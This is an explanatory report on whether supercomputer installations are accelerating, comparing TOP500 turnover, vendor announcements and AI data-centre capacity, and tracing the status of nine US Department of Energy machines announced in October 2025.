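# The pace of new supercomputer installations and what it means for frontier AI training capacity

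## What a supercomputer is and how its capacity is measured

A supercomputer is a large number of processors joined by a fast network so that they can work on one problem. National laboratories and chip vendors have announced new supercomputers at a rising rate since 2025, yet only 27 new machines entered the TOP500, the best-known supercomputer ranking, in November 2026, the fewest ever according to TOP500 (2026). Over the same period, the largest AI data centres, most of which are not in the ranking, grew several-fold. Announcements, ranked machines and data centres are different things, so these trends can all occur at once.

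### Processors, network and power

Most large machines combine two kinds of chip. Central processors (CPUs) run the operating system and direct the work, while accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), perform the same arithmetic operation many times at once. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reported that 291 of the 500 machines in the November 2026 ranking had accelerators. The machines also have memory, a network that moves data between the chips, and equipment for power and cooling.

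According to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, pairs AMD processors with AMD accelerators, links them through a network called Slingshot-11 and draws about 30 megawatts. LineShine, the machine in Shenzhen that took first place from it that month, has no accelerators. It has 13.8 million processor cores (a core is one independent calculating unit on a chip) and draws about 42 megawatts.

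Training a large AI model depends on the network between the chips as much as on the chips themselves. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them a little at a time until the output improves. In each step, the chips process a batch of examples, calculate how every parameter should change, combine their results and update the model before the next step begins. The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split them across many chips. They also split up the examples, because one chip would take centuries to process them all. The chips have to exchange data at every step, and a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. Ten thousand chips on one good network are therefore much more useful for training than ten thousand chips in a hundred unconnected server rooms.

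### Operations, speed and number formats

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. HPC Challenge, a benchmark project, counts two FLOP when a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single action. FLOP measures the total number of operations in a calculation, and FLOP/s measures how many a machine performs per second. In the industry, "flops" can mean either.

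Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, produces a million results. Each result needs about 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions, so the whole calculation takes about 2 billion FLOP. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s finishes it in two millionths of a second. A training run of 10^25 FLOP (a round number for illustration) would take the same chip 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years. Twenty thousand such chips would need just under six days if they all ran at full speed throughout, which never happens in practice.

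The rate means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the machine uses to store each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits, and a 16-bit number only two or three. Physical simulations usually need 64 bits because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much lower precision. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI training moved from 32 bits to 16 and partly to 8 between 2019 and 2025. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, less memory and less network traffic, so a chip designed for them processes more of them per second.

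How much faster a machine runs at lower precision depends on its design. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, reaches 1.012 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s) on High Performance Linpack (HPL), the 64-bit benchmark used for the TOP500 ranking. It reaches 11.6 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, a related benchmark that permits lower precision, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System*. LineShine reaches 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL and 7.92 on HPL-MxP. It is therefore more than twice as fast as Aurora on HPL but about a third slower on HPL-MxP, which is closer to AI work.

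Vendors' headline figures widen the gap further. Nvidia and Oracle promised up to 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance" from Solstice and Equinox, two planned systems at Argonne with 110,000 chips between them. That is 20 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, which is plausible only at very low precision, most likely 4 bits. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* cautions that the number needs interpretation because the TOP500 rates machines differently. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the two systems would be a thousand times as fast as LineShine, at 2.198 exaflops.

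Peak speed also differs from measured speed. Engineers calculate the theoretical peak from the number of operations the chips can complete per clock cycle, and TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares it to a speed of light for the machine. LineShine reaches about 80% of its 64-bit peak on HPL and Aurora about 51%. HPL suits supercomputers unusually well, so even these shares overstate their usual performance. On HPCG, a benchmark in which processors spend much of their time waiting for memory and the network, LineShine reaches 0.022 exaflop/s, a hundredth of its HPL score.

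Analysts compare AI sites that use different chips by converting their capacity into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, a chip that became widespread in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) defines one H100e as the peak performance of one H100. At 16 bits, that is about 10^15 FLOP/s for "dense" calculations, which excludes the higher rate vendors advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. Pilz and colleagues' figures for Colossus, xAI's system in Memphis, match this rate. They list 200,000 chips of the H100 family and 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

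The conversion, and therefore any comparison between countries in H100e, still depends on the number format chosen. Pilz and colleagues take each system's speed in the lowest precision its chips support, down to 8 bits, and divide it by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is roughly double its 16-bit speed. On this measure, the American systems in their data came to 850,000 H100e in March 2025 and the Chinese ones to 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. In 16-bit precision, the same paper's totals are 9.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s for the American systems and 1.9 × 10^20 for the Chinese ones, a ratio of less than five to one. The Chinese total evidently includes a larger share of hardware that gains little speed from 8-bit formats.

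### Machine, campus and fleet

People use "supercomputer" loosely for things of very different sizes. A cluster is a group of servers on one network that can share a job, and a supercomputer is a large cluster with an especially fast network. A campus may hold several clusters, in one building or many. A company's fleet is all of its chips at every site, and most of those chips cannot work together on one problem.

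The company that owns the chips is often not the one that trains on them, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. For example, Epoch AI's data lists the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, under OpenAI's name, with Oracle as the owner.

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus that can support the training of large models. It must contain AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs, and when it first operates it must reach at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at that time. When Colossus led with 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, the threshold was 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 2,000 H100s. A leader with five times the performance would raise the threshold to about 10,000 H100s.

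A threshold that rises with the leading system is sensible for a study of the frontier, since a system that was impressive in 2019 would be trivial now. But it affects any count of new systems. If the leader grows faster than the rest, fewer new systems qualify each year, even if builders install more machines than before. The dataset is also a sample, which its compilers estimate covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

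Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, defines an AI data centre more loosely, as one or more buildings near each other that run specialised AI hardware and share a hardware owner or facility operator. As a rule of thumb, "near" means less than 10 kilometres apart, and the buildings need not share a network. Epoch AI's figure of 1,475,000 H100e for Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus and the largest known site in November 2026, is therefore the site's total capacity, which may not all be usable for a single training run.

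Another measure of a site's size is its power in watts. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overhead typically bring the facility's total power to about 1.3 times its IT power. Colossus 2 has an IT power of 1,246 megawatts, nearly thirty times what LineShine draws.

### How the TOP500 works

The TOP500 list has appeared every June and November since 1993, each time alongside a conference on high-performance computing. Under its call for participation, a site or vendor that wants a place on the list has to submit the machine's specification and its HPL result. For a November edition, new sites have to submit by October 24 and have the system installed by November 1.

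HPL measures how fast a machine solves a dense system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns. The standard method takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, and the machine's speed is that number divided by the running time. Solving ten million equations takes about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, so a machine that finishes in 670 seconds scores 1 exaflop/s. The operator may choose the *n* that gives the highest speed, generally the largest that fits in memory. The rules forbid algorithms that need fewer operations than the formula assumes, because the score would then include operations the machine never performed. They also forbid calculating in lower precision and refining the result afterwards, and emulating 64-bit arithmetic with integers.

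Other rules protect the list as a statistical record of the market. A listed machine must be general-purpose and remain in use for an extended period, which excludes hardware assembled only for the benchmark. Systems at a vendor's own sites may make up at most 5% of that vendor's listed performance. The compilers check a random sample of entries directly with the sites.

Submitting results to the TOP500 list is voluntary. TOP500 describes the list as covering only the most powerful systems "known to us", and The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) refers to machines that "happened to submit" results. LineShine first appeared on the list at number one. In March 2025, the top-ranked system, El Capitan, had 22% of the 16-bit performance of Colossus, which was not on the list.

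The list also always has 500 places. To enter, a machine has to beat the slowest one on the list, which ran at 2.857 petaflop/s (thousandths of an exaflop/s) in November 2026, and it pushes another machine out. The pace of installation is therefore reflected in the list's turnover, the number of machines on an edition that were absent from the previous one, rather than in its length. Turnover misses new machines that are below the threshold or whose owners don't submit them, and it counts an old machine as new if its owner submits it late.

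### Four meanings of "accelerating"

A claim that supercomputer installations are accelerating could refer to any of these:

- Announcements per year. Nvidia counted more than 80 scientific systems unveiled in the year to November 2025, according to Porter (2025), in *NVIDIA Accelerates AI for Over 80 New Science Systems Worldwide*. Announced machines may open years later, or never.
- New machines in operation per year. TOP500 turnover is the usual stand-in, with the gaps just described.
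- Capacity added per year, in FLOP/s or H100e, however many machines it comes in.
- The size of the largest site. This probably matters most for frontier training, because it limits what a run on one campus can use.

"Accelerating" is a stronger claim than "growing". Total capacity grows whenever owners install more than they retire, but installation accelerates only if they add more this year than last year. Tom's Hardware reported that the combined HPL performance of the 500 listed machines rose by 4.4% between June and November 2026, to 19.57 exaflop/s. That is a gain of about 0.8 exaflop/s, whereas LineShine alone had added 2.2 exaflop/s to the June list. Listed capacity therefore kept growing, but almost certainly more slowly than before.

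A hypothetical example shows how much the four measures can diverge. Suppose builders install 40 small machines of 2,000 H100e each in the first year, then 30, 20 and 10 in the next three years. They also install one large machine of 20,000 H100e in the first year, two of 70,000 in the second, one of 260,000 in the third and four of 100,000 in the fourth. Each machine has its own site, and the number of announcements rises throughout the four years.

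| Year | Announcements | New machines in operation | Capacity added (H100e) | Largest site (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 41 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 32 | 200,000 | 70,000 |
| 3 | 120 | 21 | 300,000 | 260,000 |
| 4 | 150 | 14 | 420,000 | 260,000 |

The number of new machines falls by two thirds while the capacity added each year more than quadruples. In the fourth year, more capacity is added than in any earlier year, but the largest site does not grow, so a developer who wants to train on one campus has no more capacity available than the year before. If the owners of the large machines also decline to submit them to a ranking, it lists 40, 30, 20 and then 10 new machines over the four years, and the capacity it records as added each year falls from 80,000 to 20,000 H100e.

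## Counting new systems in rankings and announcements

To check a claim that supercomputers are arriving faster, someone has to count them in the same way over several periods. The work has four steps:

1. Choose a register, meaning a list of machines that its compilers update regularly under known rules. The TOP500 is a good one for large scientific machines. A vendor's press release is a poor one, because it usually contains a total without the full list behind it.
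2. Define "new". A machine may count as new when a vendor announces it, when engineers install it, when users start work on it or when its owner first submits it to a ranking. These dates can be years apart.
3. Build a series under that one definition, for as many periods as possible.
4. Compare the periods. A single count can't show an acceleration, however large it is.

### New machines on the TOP500

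According to ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023), each edition of the TOP500 added more than 125 machines, over a quarter of the list, when the site began counting in 2018. The two 2022 editions added only 41 and 39.

The Next Platform's *AMD Now Has More Compute On The Top500 Than Nvidia* (2024) counts 49 new machines in June 2024 and 61 that November. For June 2025, GuruFocus' *Nvidia Powers Half of Top Supercomputers; AMD Leads in CPU Cores* (2025) reports a count of 48 by Wells Fargo analysts. The Next Platform counted 45 in November 2025. The 27 new machines in November 2026 make up 5.4% of the list.

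| Edition | New machines | Total HPL performance (exaflop/s) | Entry level (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 44 | 5.24 | – |
| November 2023 | 48 | 7.01 | – |
| June 2024 | 49 | 8.21 | 2.13 |
| November 2024 | 61 | 11.72 | 2.31 |
| June 2025 | 48 | 13.84 | 2.44 |
| November 2025 | 45 | 14.99 | – |
| June 2026 | 28 to 40 (estimate) | 18.73 | 2.66 |
| November 2026 | 27 | 19.57 | 2.86 |

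Different people compiled these counts, so small differences between editions mean little. The Next Platform found 209 machines with accelerators on the November 2024 list, while TOP500 found 210. The drop to 27 is far larger than this one-machine difference. The eight counts from 2022 to 2025 average 47 with a standard deviation of about 7, so 27 is nearly three standard deviations below the average.

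The June 2026 figure is an estimate because TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) doesn't count new machines. It does report that the slowest machine on the June list had ranked 476th six months earlier. The 24 machines below it had therefore dropped off, unless an upgrade lifted one of them, and new machines had taken their places. New machines also replace those that retire from higher ranks, so the full count is larger than 24.

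The same method undercounts new machines in three earlier editions where the actual count is known. The slowest machine had previously ranked 458th in TOP500's *Highlights* (2024) for June 2024, 455th in TOP500's *Highlights* (2024) for November 2024 and 456th in TOP500's *Highlights* (2025) for June 2025. These rankings give estimates of 42, 45 and 44 new machines, but the actual counts were 49, 61 and 48, so the method fell short by 4 to 16. A similar shortfall in June 2026 would mean 28 to 40 new machines. The true number is probably near the top of that range, since TOP500 called November's 27 the lowest ever "by a wide margin".

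The ranking gained 80 machines in 2022, 92 in 2023, 110 in 2024, 93 in 2025 and between 55 and 67 in 2026. The slowdown therefore probably began before November 2026.

Turnover has been low before. The slowest machine in November 2014 had ranked 421st on the previous list, which TOP500 described as the lowest turnover in two decades. The following July, The Next Platform (2015) reported that turnover at both the top and the bottom of the list was slower than at any time since 1993. Turnover then picked up. The slowest machine in June 2019 had ranked 406th on the previous list, according to TOP500 (2019), which implies about 94 or more new systems. Turnover hit another record low in November 2020, which TOP500 (2020) announced in the title of its release and the industry blamed on the pandemic. It also rose from about 40 new systems in 2022 to 61 in late 2024, so the level of November 2026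 may not last.

### Capacity and the entry level

Total capacity on the list rose by 3.74 exaflop/s in the six months to June 2026 and by only 0.84 in the next six, but half-year figures are noisy because one machine can dominate them, as LineShine did in June. Listed capacity grew by 4.7 exaflop/s in the year to November 2024, by 3.3 in the year to November 2025 and by 4.6 in the year to November 2026. Without the largest newcomer of each year (El Capitan, JUPITER and LineShine), the gains are 3.0, 2.3 and 2.4. With or without those machines, annual growth shows neither an acceleration nor a collapse like the one in the number of new machines.

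Some of the growth came from machines already on the list. Aurora rose from 0.585 to 1.012 exaflop/s in June 2024 as its builders completed more of it, and this increase was over a third of that edition's total gain. In November 2025, a higher score for El Capitan and the completion of JUPITER accounted for almost a quarter of the gain.

A second check is to add up the capacity of the new machines alone. By The Next Platform's reckoning, the 49 new machines of June 2024 had a combined 64-bit peak of 1.2 exaflop/s, and the 61 of November 2024 had 5.2 exaflop/s. The number of new machines rose by a quarter, but their capacity more than quadrupled, mostly because El Capitan was among them. The 45 new machines of November 2025 had a combined peak of 1.5 exaflop/s.

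The entry level, the speed of the slowest machine on the list, rose by 7.3% between June and November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. The speed needed for 50th place rose by 12%. TOP500 took the higher thresholds as a sign that installed capability is still growing, but the growth is slow by the list's historical standards. According to TOP500, the entry level grew by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and by 55% a year in the five years to 2014. From June 2024 to June 2026, it rose from 2.13 to 2.66 petaflop/s, or about 12% a year. The Next Platform estimated in November 2025 that if the old trend had continued, a machine would by then have needed more than 10 petaflop/s to make the list.

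### What the vendors counted

Nvidia's count of over 80 scientific systems covers everything "unveiled" in the year to November 2025, whether or not anyone could use it yet. Porter describes 19 systems in enough detail to classify. Five existed at the time: JUPITER in Germany, Gefion in Denmark, Isambard-AI in Britain, ABCI-Q in Japan and a system of fewer than 100 chips at Tokyo University of Technology. The other 14 were under construction or planned, including nine for American universities and national laboratories. Nvidia chose which systems to write about, so the share already running may be different among the other sixty or so.

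The company's capacity total depends even more on future machines. It credited the 80-odd systems with a combined 4,500 exaflops of "AI performance", which is measured at low precision. If that total included Solstice and Equinox at their promised combined 2,200 exaflops, the two unbuilt machines made up nearly half of it.

In June 2026, Nvidia announced that "a record 35" of its supercomputers were in development across Europe. A longer version of the announcement, published by IT-Online, called this Europe's largest one-year expansion of supercomputers, with 800 AI exaflops "deployed or announced" since the year before. That total combines working machines with planned ones. The 35 also include JUPITER, although its operators had inaugurated it the previous September.

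The machines also differ greatly in size, though each adds one to the count. Plans call for over 8,000 GPUs in IT4LIA, an Italian project, and 400 in Mimer, at Linköping University in Sweden.

As of SC26, the November 2026 supercomputing conference, AMD products powered 202 machines on the new TOP500 list, up from 177 a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). This counts all listed machines that use AMD chips, old and new, so it can rise when AMD wins orders from Intel even if the world installs no more supercomputers than before.

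None of these figures shows an acceleration. Porter's total covers one year, with no earlier year for comparison. The European claim of a "record" implies an earlier, smaller number, but neither version of the announcement gives it, so nobody can check whether Nvidia counted planned machines and upgrades the same way then. The closest comparison is the TOP500, which gained 93 machines from all vendors in the same year that Nvidia counted its 80. So 80 is not extraordinary, even if all of those machines eventually run.

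### Where counts go wrong

A count of new systems can include several phases or modules of one machine. Before completing JUPITER, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre had two smaller precursors on the TOP500, JEDI in June 2024 and JETI by that November. JUPITER itself followed in June 2025 with a result from a partial system. In November 2020, two modules of an older Jülich machine, JUWELS, held separate places on the list, 7th and 44th, although software joins them into one system. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre had both Alps and a smaller "preAlps" on the June 2024 list. Anyone who wants to count projects has to merge such entries by hand.

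The TOP500 usually treats an upgraded machine as the same entry, so it didn't count Nvidia's Selene as new when it doubled in size in 2020, or Alps when it grew from 270 to 435 petaflop/s in 2024. Nvidia's European figure, however, includes an AI extension to MareNostrum 5, an existing machine in Barcelona. The TOP500 isn't fully consistent either, since it separately lists a GPU extension to Levante, the German climate computing centre's machine. Either rule is defensible, but a data series that switches between them will show changes that didn't happen.

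Vendors also repeat announcements. JUPITER appears both in Porter's account of the systems unveiled up to November 2025 and among the 35 "in development" in June 2026, so adding the two totals would count it twice. A large machine can easily be reported when its owner signs the contract, when the first racks arrive and when it opens. Keeping a list of names and entering each machine once, on the date that the chosen definition requires, avoids double counting.

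Finally, a vendor's total leaves out its rivals' machines and overlaps with their totals. LineShine, the fastest new machine of 2026, uses neither Nvidia nor AMD chips. Nvidia claimed nearly nine in ten of the systems new to the June 2026 list and AMD (2026) claimed 41%, which adds up to about 130%. Both can be right, because many machines combine AMD processors with Nvidia accelerators or an Nvidia network. Nvidia also claims to run 81% of the whole list, or about 405 machines, but only 238 of those have its GPUs, and the claim rests partly on its network equipment.

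### Why the ranking and the announcements diverge

TOP500 turnover fell in two stages, probably for different reasons. The number of new systems per edition fell from over 125 in 2018 to about 40 in 2022. In the second stage, it fell to 27 in November 2026, from an average of 47.

Chinese withdrawals fit the first stage well. In November 2019 China had 227 machines on the list. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* described many of them as having "dubious HPC pedigree" and belonging to internet companies. Lenovo, a Chinese vendor, was also submitting clusters that hosted websites, and ServeTheHome noticed fewer of these by late 2023. So part of the turnover in 2018 came from ordinary server clusters, and their disappearance is weak evidence about supercomputers.

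If Chinese machines made up about 45% of the newcomers in 2018, the same as their share of the whole list in 2019, there would have been about 56 of them per edition. If no new Chinese machines were entering by 2022, their absence would explain about two thirds of the first fall. This rough estimate is likely to be an upper limit. TechSpot (2026) reports that China stopped submitting its most capable systems in 2023, when relations with the United States worsened, so some Chinese machines presumably still entered in 2022.

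China's absence does not explain the second stage of the decline. China's count of listed systems fell from 80 to 63 in November 2024, according to insideHPC's *TOP500 at SC24* (2024), and to 46 in June 2025. TOP500 noted that China introduced no new machines on either list, but those lists still included 61 and 48 new systems, all from other countries. China returned in 2026 with LineShine in June and a China Telecom system in November, which ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) describes. The number of new systems from other countries therefore fell even more than the total.

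China's old machines are still dropping off the list, though. China had 30 systems on it in June 2026, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and 18 in November, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). So at least 12 of the 27 machines that left the list in November were Chinese.

Longer lifetimes are harder to test as an explanation for low turnover, because low turnover itself means that machines stay on the list longer. If 125 new machines enter a list of 500 every six months, the average machine stays for four editions, or two years. With 47 new machines, the average stay is a little over five years, and with 27 it would be about nine, if that rate continued. Fugaku, in Japan, came first in June 2020 and was still ninth in November 2026.

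A machine can stay listed because its owner has put off buying a successor or because nobody else's new machine has displaced it, and turnover alone can't show which. The Next Platform's explanation in 2024 was that large machines were becoming more expensive, even as each unit of performance became cheaper, and that smaller centres were not adding capacity fast enough. That would lengthen lifetimes, but the trend dates back at least to the low of 2015, so this explanation fits a slow decline better than a sudden drop in 2026.

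**Chips going to AI buyers** is the explanation that the TOP500's organisers prefer for the latest low. Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and the organisers think growth has shifted to these companies' "AI factories", as ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reported. ITPro adds that memory and other components have become hard to get because these companies dominate the market. Only a shortage would reduce the number of new scientific machines, since growth can shift to AI companies while laboratories go on buying as much as before. The organisers' comments, as ITPro quotes them, support a shift in growth more than a shortage.

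The timing also counts against this explanation. Turnover rose from about 40 in 2022 to 61 in November 2024, while AI companies were buying every H100 they could get. Accelerators were still obtainable in 2026. The number of listed machines with them rose by 16 between June and November, so at least 16 of the 27 newcomers had them, unless some older machines were upgraded with them.

The best direct evidence of a squeeze comes from Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, one of three laboratories responsible for US nuclear weapons. In Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026), Steve Monk, who manages Sandia's high-performance computing team, said the pressure came from computing and from the supply chain, and called the outlook "a bit stressful in terms of our ability to deliver to the mission".

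The other is chip design. Sandia needs 64-bit arithmetic to simulate, for instance, what happens when one nuclear warhead detonates near another, but chip designers who cater to AI buyers have less reason to devote circuits to it. Ian Cutress, chief analyst at the consulting firm More Than Moore, said the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips had declined by some measures. Nvidia's Daniel Ernst replied that the company remained committed to scientific computing and wanted a balanced chip. AMD is releasing a version of its chips for scientific work.

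Sandia has responded by testing chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up. James Laros, who oversees the testing programme, said that Sandia had to keep its options open "because the mission is not optional". In May 2026 the laboratory and its partners announced that a system with these chips had passed a set of general supercomputing tests. A decision is due in the autumn on whether to try calculations closer to real weapons work.

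This account makes a shortage of suitable chips credible, but it mostly concerns future purchases. Reuters didn't report that Sandia had cancelled or delayed any machines, and one laboratory with unusual needs can't explain a worldwide drop in new machines. Chips with weaker 64-bit performance could still keep TOP500 turnover low in the coming years, even if laboratories bought as many machines as before, because each machine would score lower on HPL and fewer would qualify for the list.

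Little of the AI build-out reaches the list because **many owners don't submit their systems**. ServeTheHome noted in 2023 that any AI installation with ten or more of Nvidia's DGX H100 servers, which hold eight chips each, could have qualified. It concluded that many of Nvidia's customers didn't care about the ranking. The Next Platform says some scientific centres boycott it too, naming China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois.

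If owners fail to submit systems at a steady rate, every edition's count is lower but the trend doesn't change. Missing submissions could explain the drop to 27 only if more owners of scientific machines stopped submitting during 2026, and there is no sign of that in the organisers' statements.

An ordinary lull between generations of machines may matter as much as any of this, since laboratories that expect a new chip soon have a good reason to wait. In November 2025 The Next Platform attributed that year's weak list to upgrade and funding cycles, and a year later TOP500 wrote that the next change at the top depended on when the next generation of large systems was ready to report.

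Many of the machines in the vendors' totals belong to that next generation. The simplest reason for the divergence is that the totals include future machines, which the ranking can't list. Lux, an AMD system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, went from announcement to 14th place on the list in a little over a year. Others are due to open in 2027. If most of the announced machines open on time and their owners submit them, turnover should recover over the next few editions. If turnover stays near 27 through 2028, either the machines are late or their owners aren't submitting them.

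## Dating a system from announcement to first use

The announced machines may be late or merely unlisted. Telling which requires their dates, and a single machine can have half a dozen. The US Department of Energy is a good test case. Its laboratories held the top three places on the TOP500 in October 2025, when the department and its suppliers announced nine more machines within a week. By December 2026, only one of the nine had definitely opened.

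### Six dates for one machine

- Announcement: a laboratory or vendor makes the plan public, sometimes more than once. The department announced Mission and Vision, two machines for Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, in October 2025. Its nuclear weapons agency announced them again the following July, as Bennet reported in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026).
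- Contract: the buyer commits money. This can come long after the announcement, and the parties often keep the date private.
- Delivery: the hardware arrives. Teton, a machine for nuclear research at Idaho National Laboratory, arrived in September 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE to Quadruple Nuclear Computing With Teton Supercomputer*.
- Benchmark: engineers complete an HPL run that qualifies for the TOP500. Teton ranked 85th before it opened to users across the country.
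- Opening: researchers can run their own jobs. For Teton this was January 2026, four months after delivery. Arco, a second Idaho machine, arrived in July 2026 and launched in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *INL Computing Facility Is First DOE-NE HPC User Facility*.
- Full size: the last phase is running. Horizon, at the University of Texas at Austin, opened in November 2026 with 4,000 GPUs and has a second phase due in 2027, according to FOX 7 Austin's *UT Austin launches Horizon, the nation's most powerful academic supercomputer*.

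The opening date matters most for training capacity and should be recorded with the number of accelerators available that day. A large training run occupies a machine for weeks or months, so an HPL run of a few hours on a half-tested system doesn't show that anyone could have trained a model on it. Aurora had passed an exaflop/s by June 2024, but insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025) reports that Argonne released it to researchers only in January 2025. The date a system reaches full size matters only if its last phase adds accelerators. Horizon's second phase adds central processors, so the system was nearly complete for training when it opened.

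Journalists often write only that a machine "came online", which could mean any of the last four dates. ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* dates Oak Ridge's Frontier, the first machine to reach an exaflop/s, to 2021 and Aurora to 2023. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility dates Frontier's first exaflop/s to 2022, and full user access followed in 2023. Mixing these dates in one data series can shift a machine's date by two years.

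Undated web pages can also be misleading. In June 2026, Oak Ridge's page for Lux had a caption giving deployment as "within the next six months", and the caption was still there after Lux opened in November.

### The nine machines of October 2025

| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | Date promised in October 2025 | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X | Early 2026 | Open since November 16, 2026 |
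| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X, number not given | 2028 | Delivery still due in 2028, users in 2029 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | First half of 2026 | "In the planning stages" in June; no known opening |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell, later reported as Vera Rubin | None | Planned, still without a date |
| Janus and Tara | Argonne | Nvidia, model not given | None | Still to be built in March; no known opening |
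| Minerva | Argonne | Nvidia, model not given | None | No known opening |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | "In the coming years" | Full deployment due in 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | "In the coming years" | Full deployment due in 2028 |

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) gives early 2026 as the date for Lux. On November 16, the day Lux appeared on the TOP500, AMD announced that scientists could use it. If "early 2026" runs to the end of March, the promised wait from announcement to opening was about 155 days. The actual wait was 385 days, which made Lux seven and a half months late.

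Equinox is harder to date. The U.S. Department of Energy promised delivery in 2026, with construction to begin immediately, in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). ITPro gave the first half of 2026, as did Marshall (2025) in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*. Yet in late June 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages".

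Laboratory pages can be out of date, as the Lux caption was, so that wording alone doesn't show whether Equinox has opened. But The Vanguard USA reported that in November Oak Ridge called Lux the first major addition to the department's computing for the Genesis Mission, its programme to apply AI to science. Equinox belongs to the same programme and would have more than twice as many GPUs, so it had almost certainly not opened by then. There is no sign that it has opened since.

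Solstice's planned capacity has grown. NVIDIA (2025) announced it with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* confirmed that the combined 2,200 exaflops promised for Solstice and Equinox is a 4-bit figure. In May 2026, after a public talk by the energy secretary and an Nvidia vice president, gentic.news' *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science* gave the plan as 100,000 chips of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, and 5,000 exaflops for Solstice alone. This is weak evidence, because the article is a machine-written summary of an Nvidia blog post.

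Dividing the new total by the originally planned number of chips gives 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, against 20 × 10^15 in the original plan. IT-Online's *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (2026) reports Nvidia's own figures for a Vera Rubin system as more than 7 exaflops from up to 144 GPUs, or about 49 × 10^15 FLOP/s each. So the planned number of chips is the same as before, and a newer chip accounts for the higher performance. The newer chip also suggests a later opening, but neither description gave a date.

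In July 2026, Argonne asked companies how they would build, run and pay for a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" on its campus. Smith's *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (2026) describes a centre with the computing power of about 100,000 GPUs and Nvidia as the "anchor partner". Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reported that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money in its first 18 months. The request doesn't mention Solstice, but the campus, supplier and number of chips match, so this is probably the same project. If so, Argonne was still looking for someone to pay for Solstice nine months after the announcement. Neither account of the request mentions Oracle, which was supposed to build Solstice.

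The three smaller Argonne machines matter less for training. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, Minerva and Tara are for inference, which means running models that are already trained, and Janus is for teaching people to use AI and supercomputers. In March 2026, HPE, which makes Janus and Tara, still described both in the future tense.

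The October package also included immediate access to Nvidia chips in Oracle's cloud. This gave the department's scientists more computing power without adding to any count of new machines.

### How the new partnerships save time, and what they cost

In a traditional procurement, a laboratory sets out its requirements, vendors compete for the contract, and the government pays for the machine. Discovery is following this route. For Lux, the department used a new model in which the vendor pays part of the cost and receives machine time in return. The department claims this cuts the time to set up a supercomputer "from years to months".

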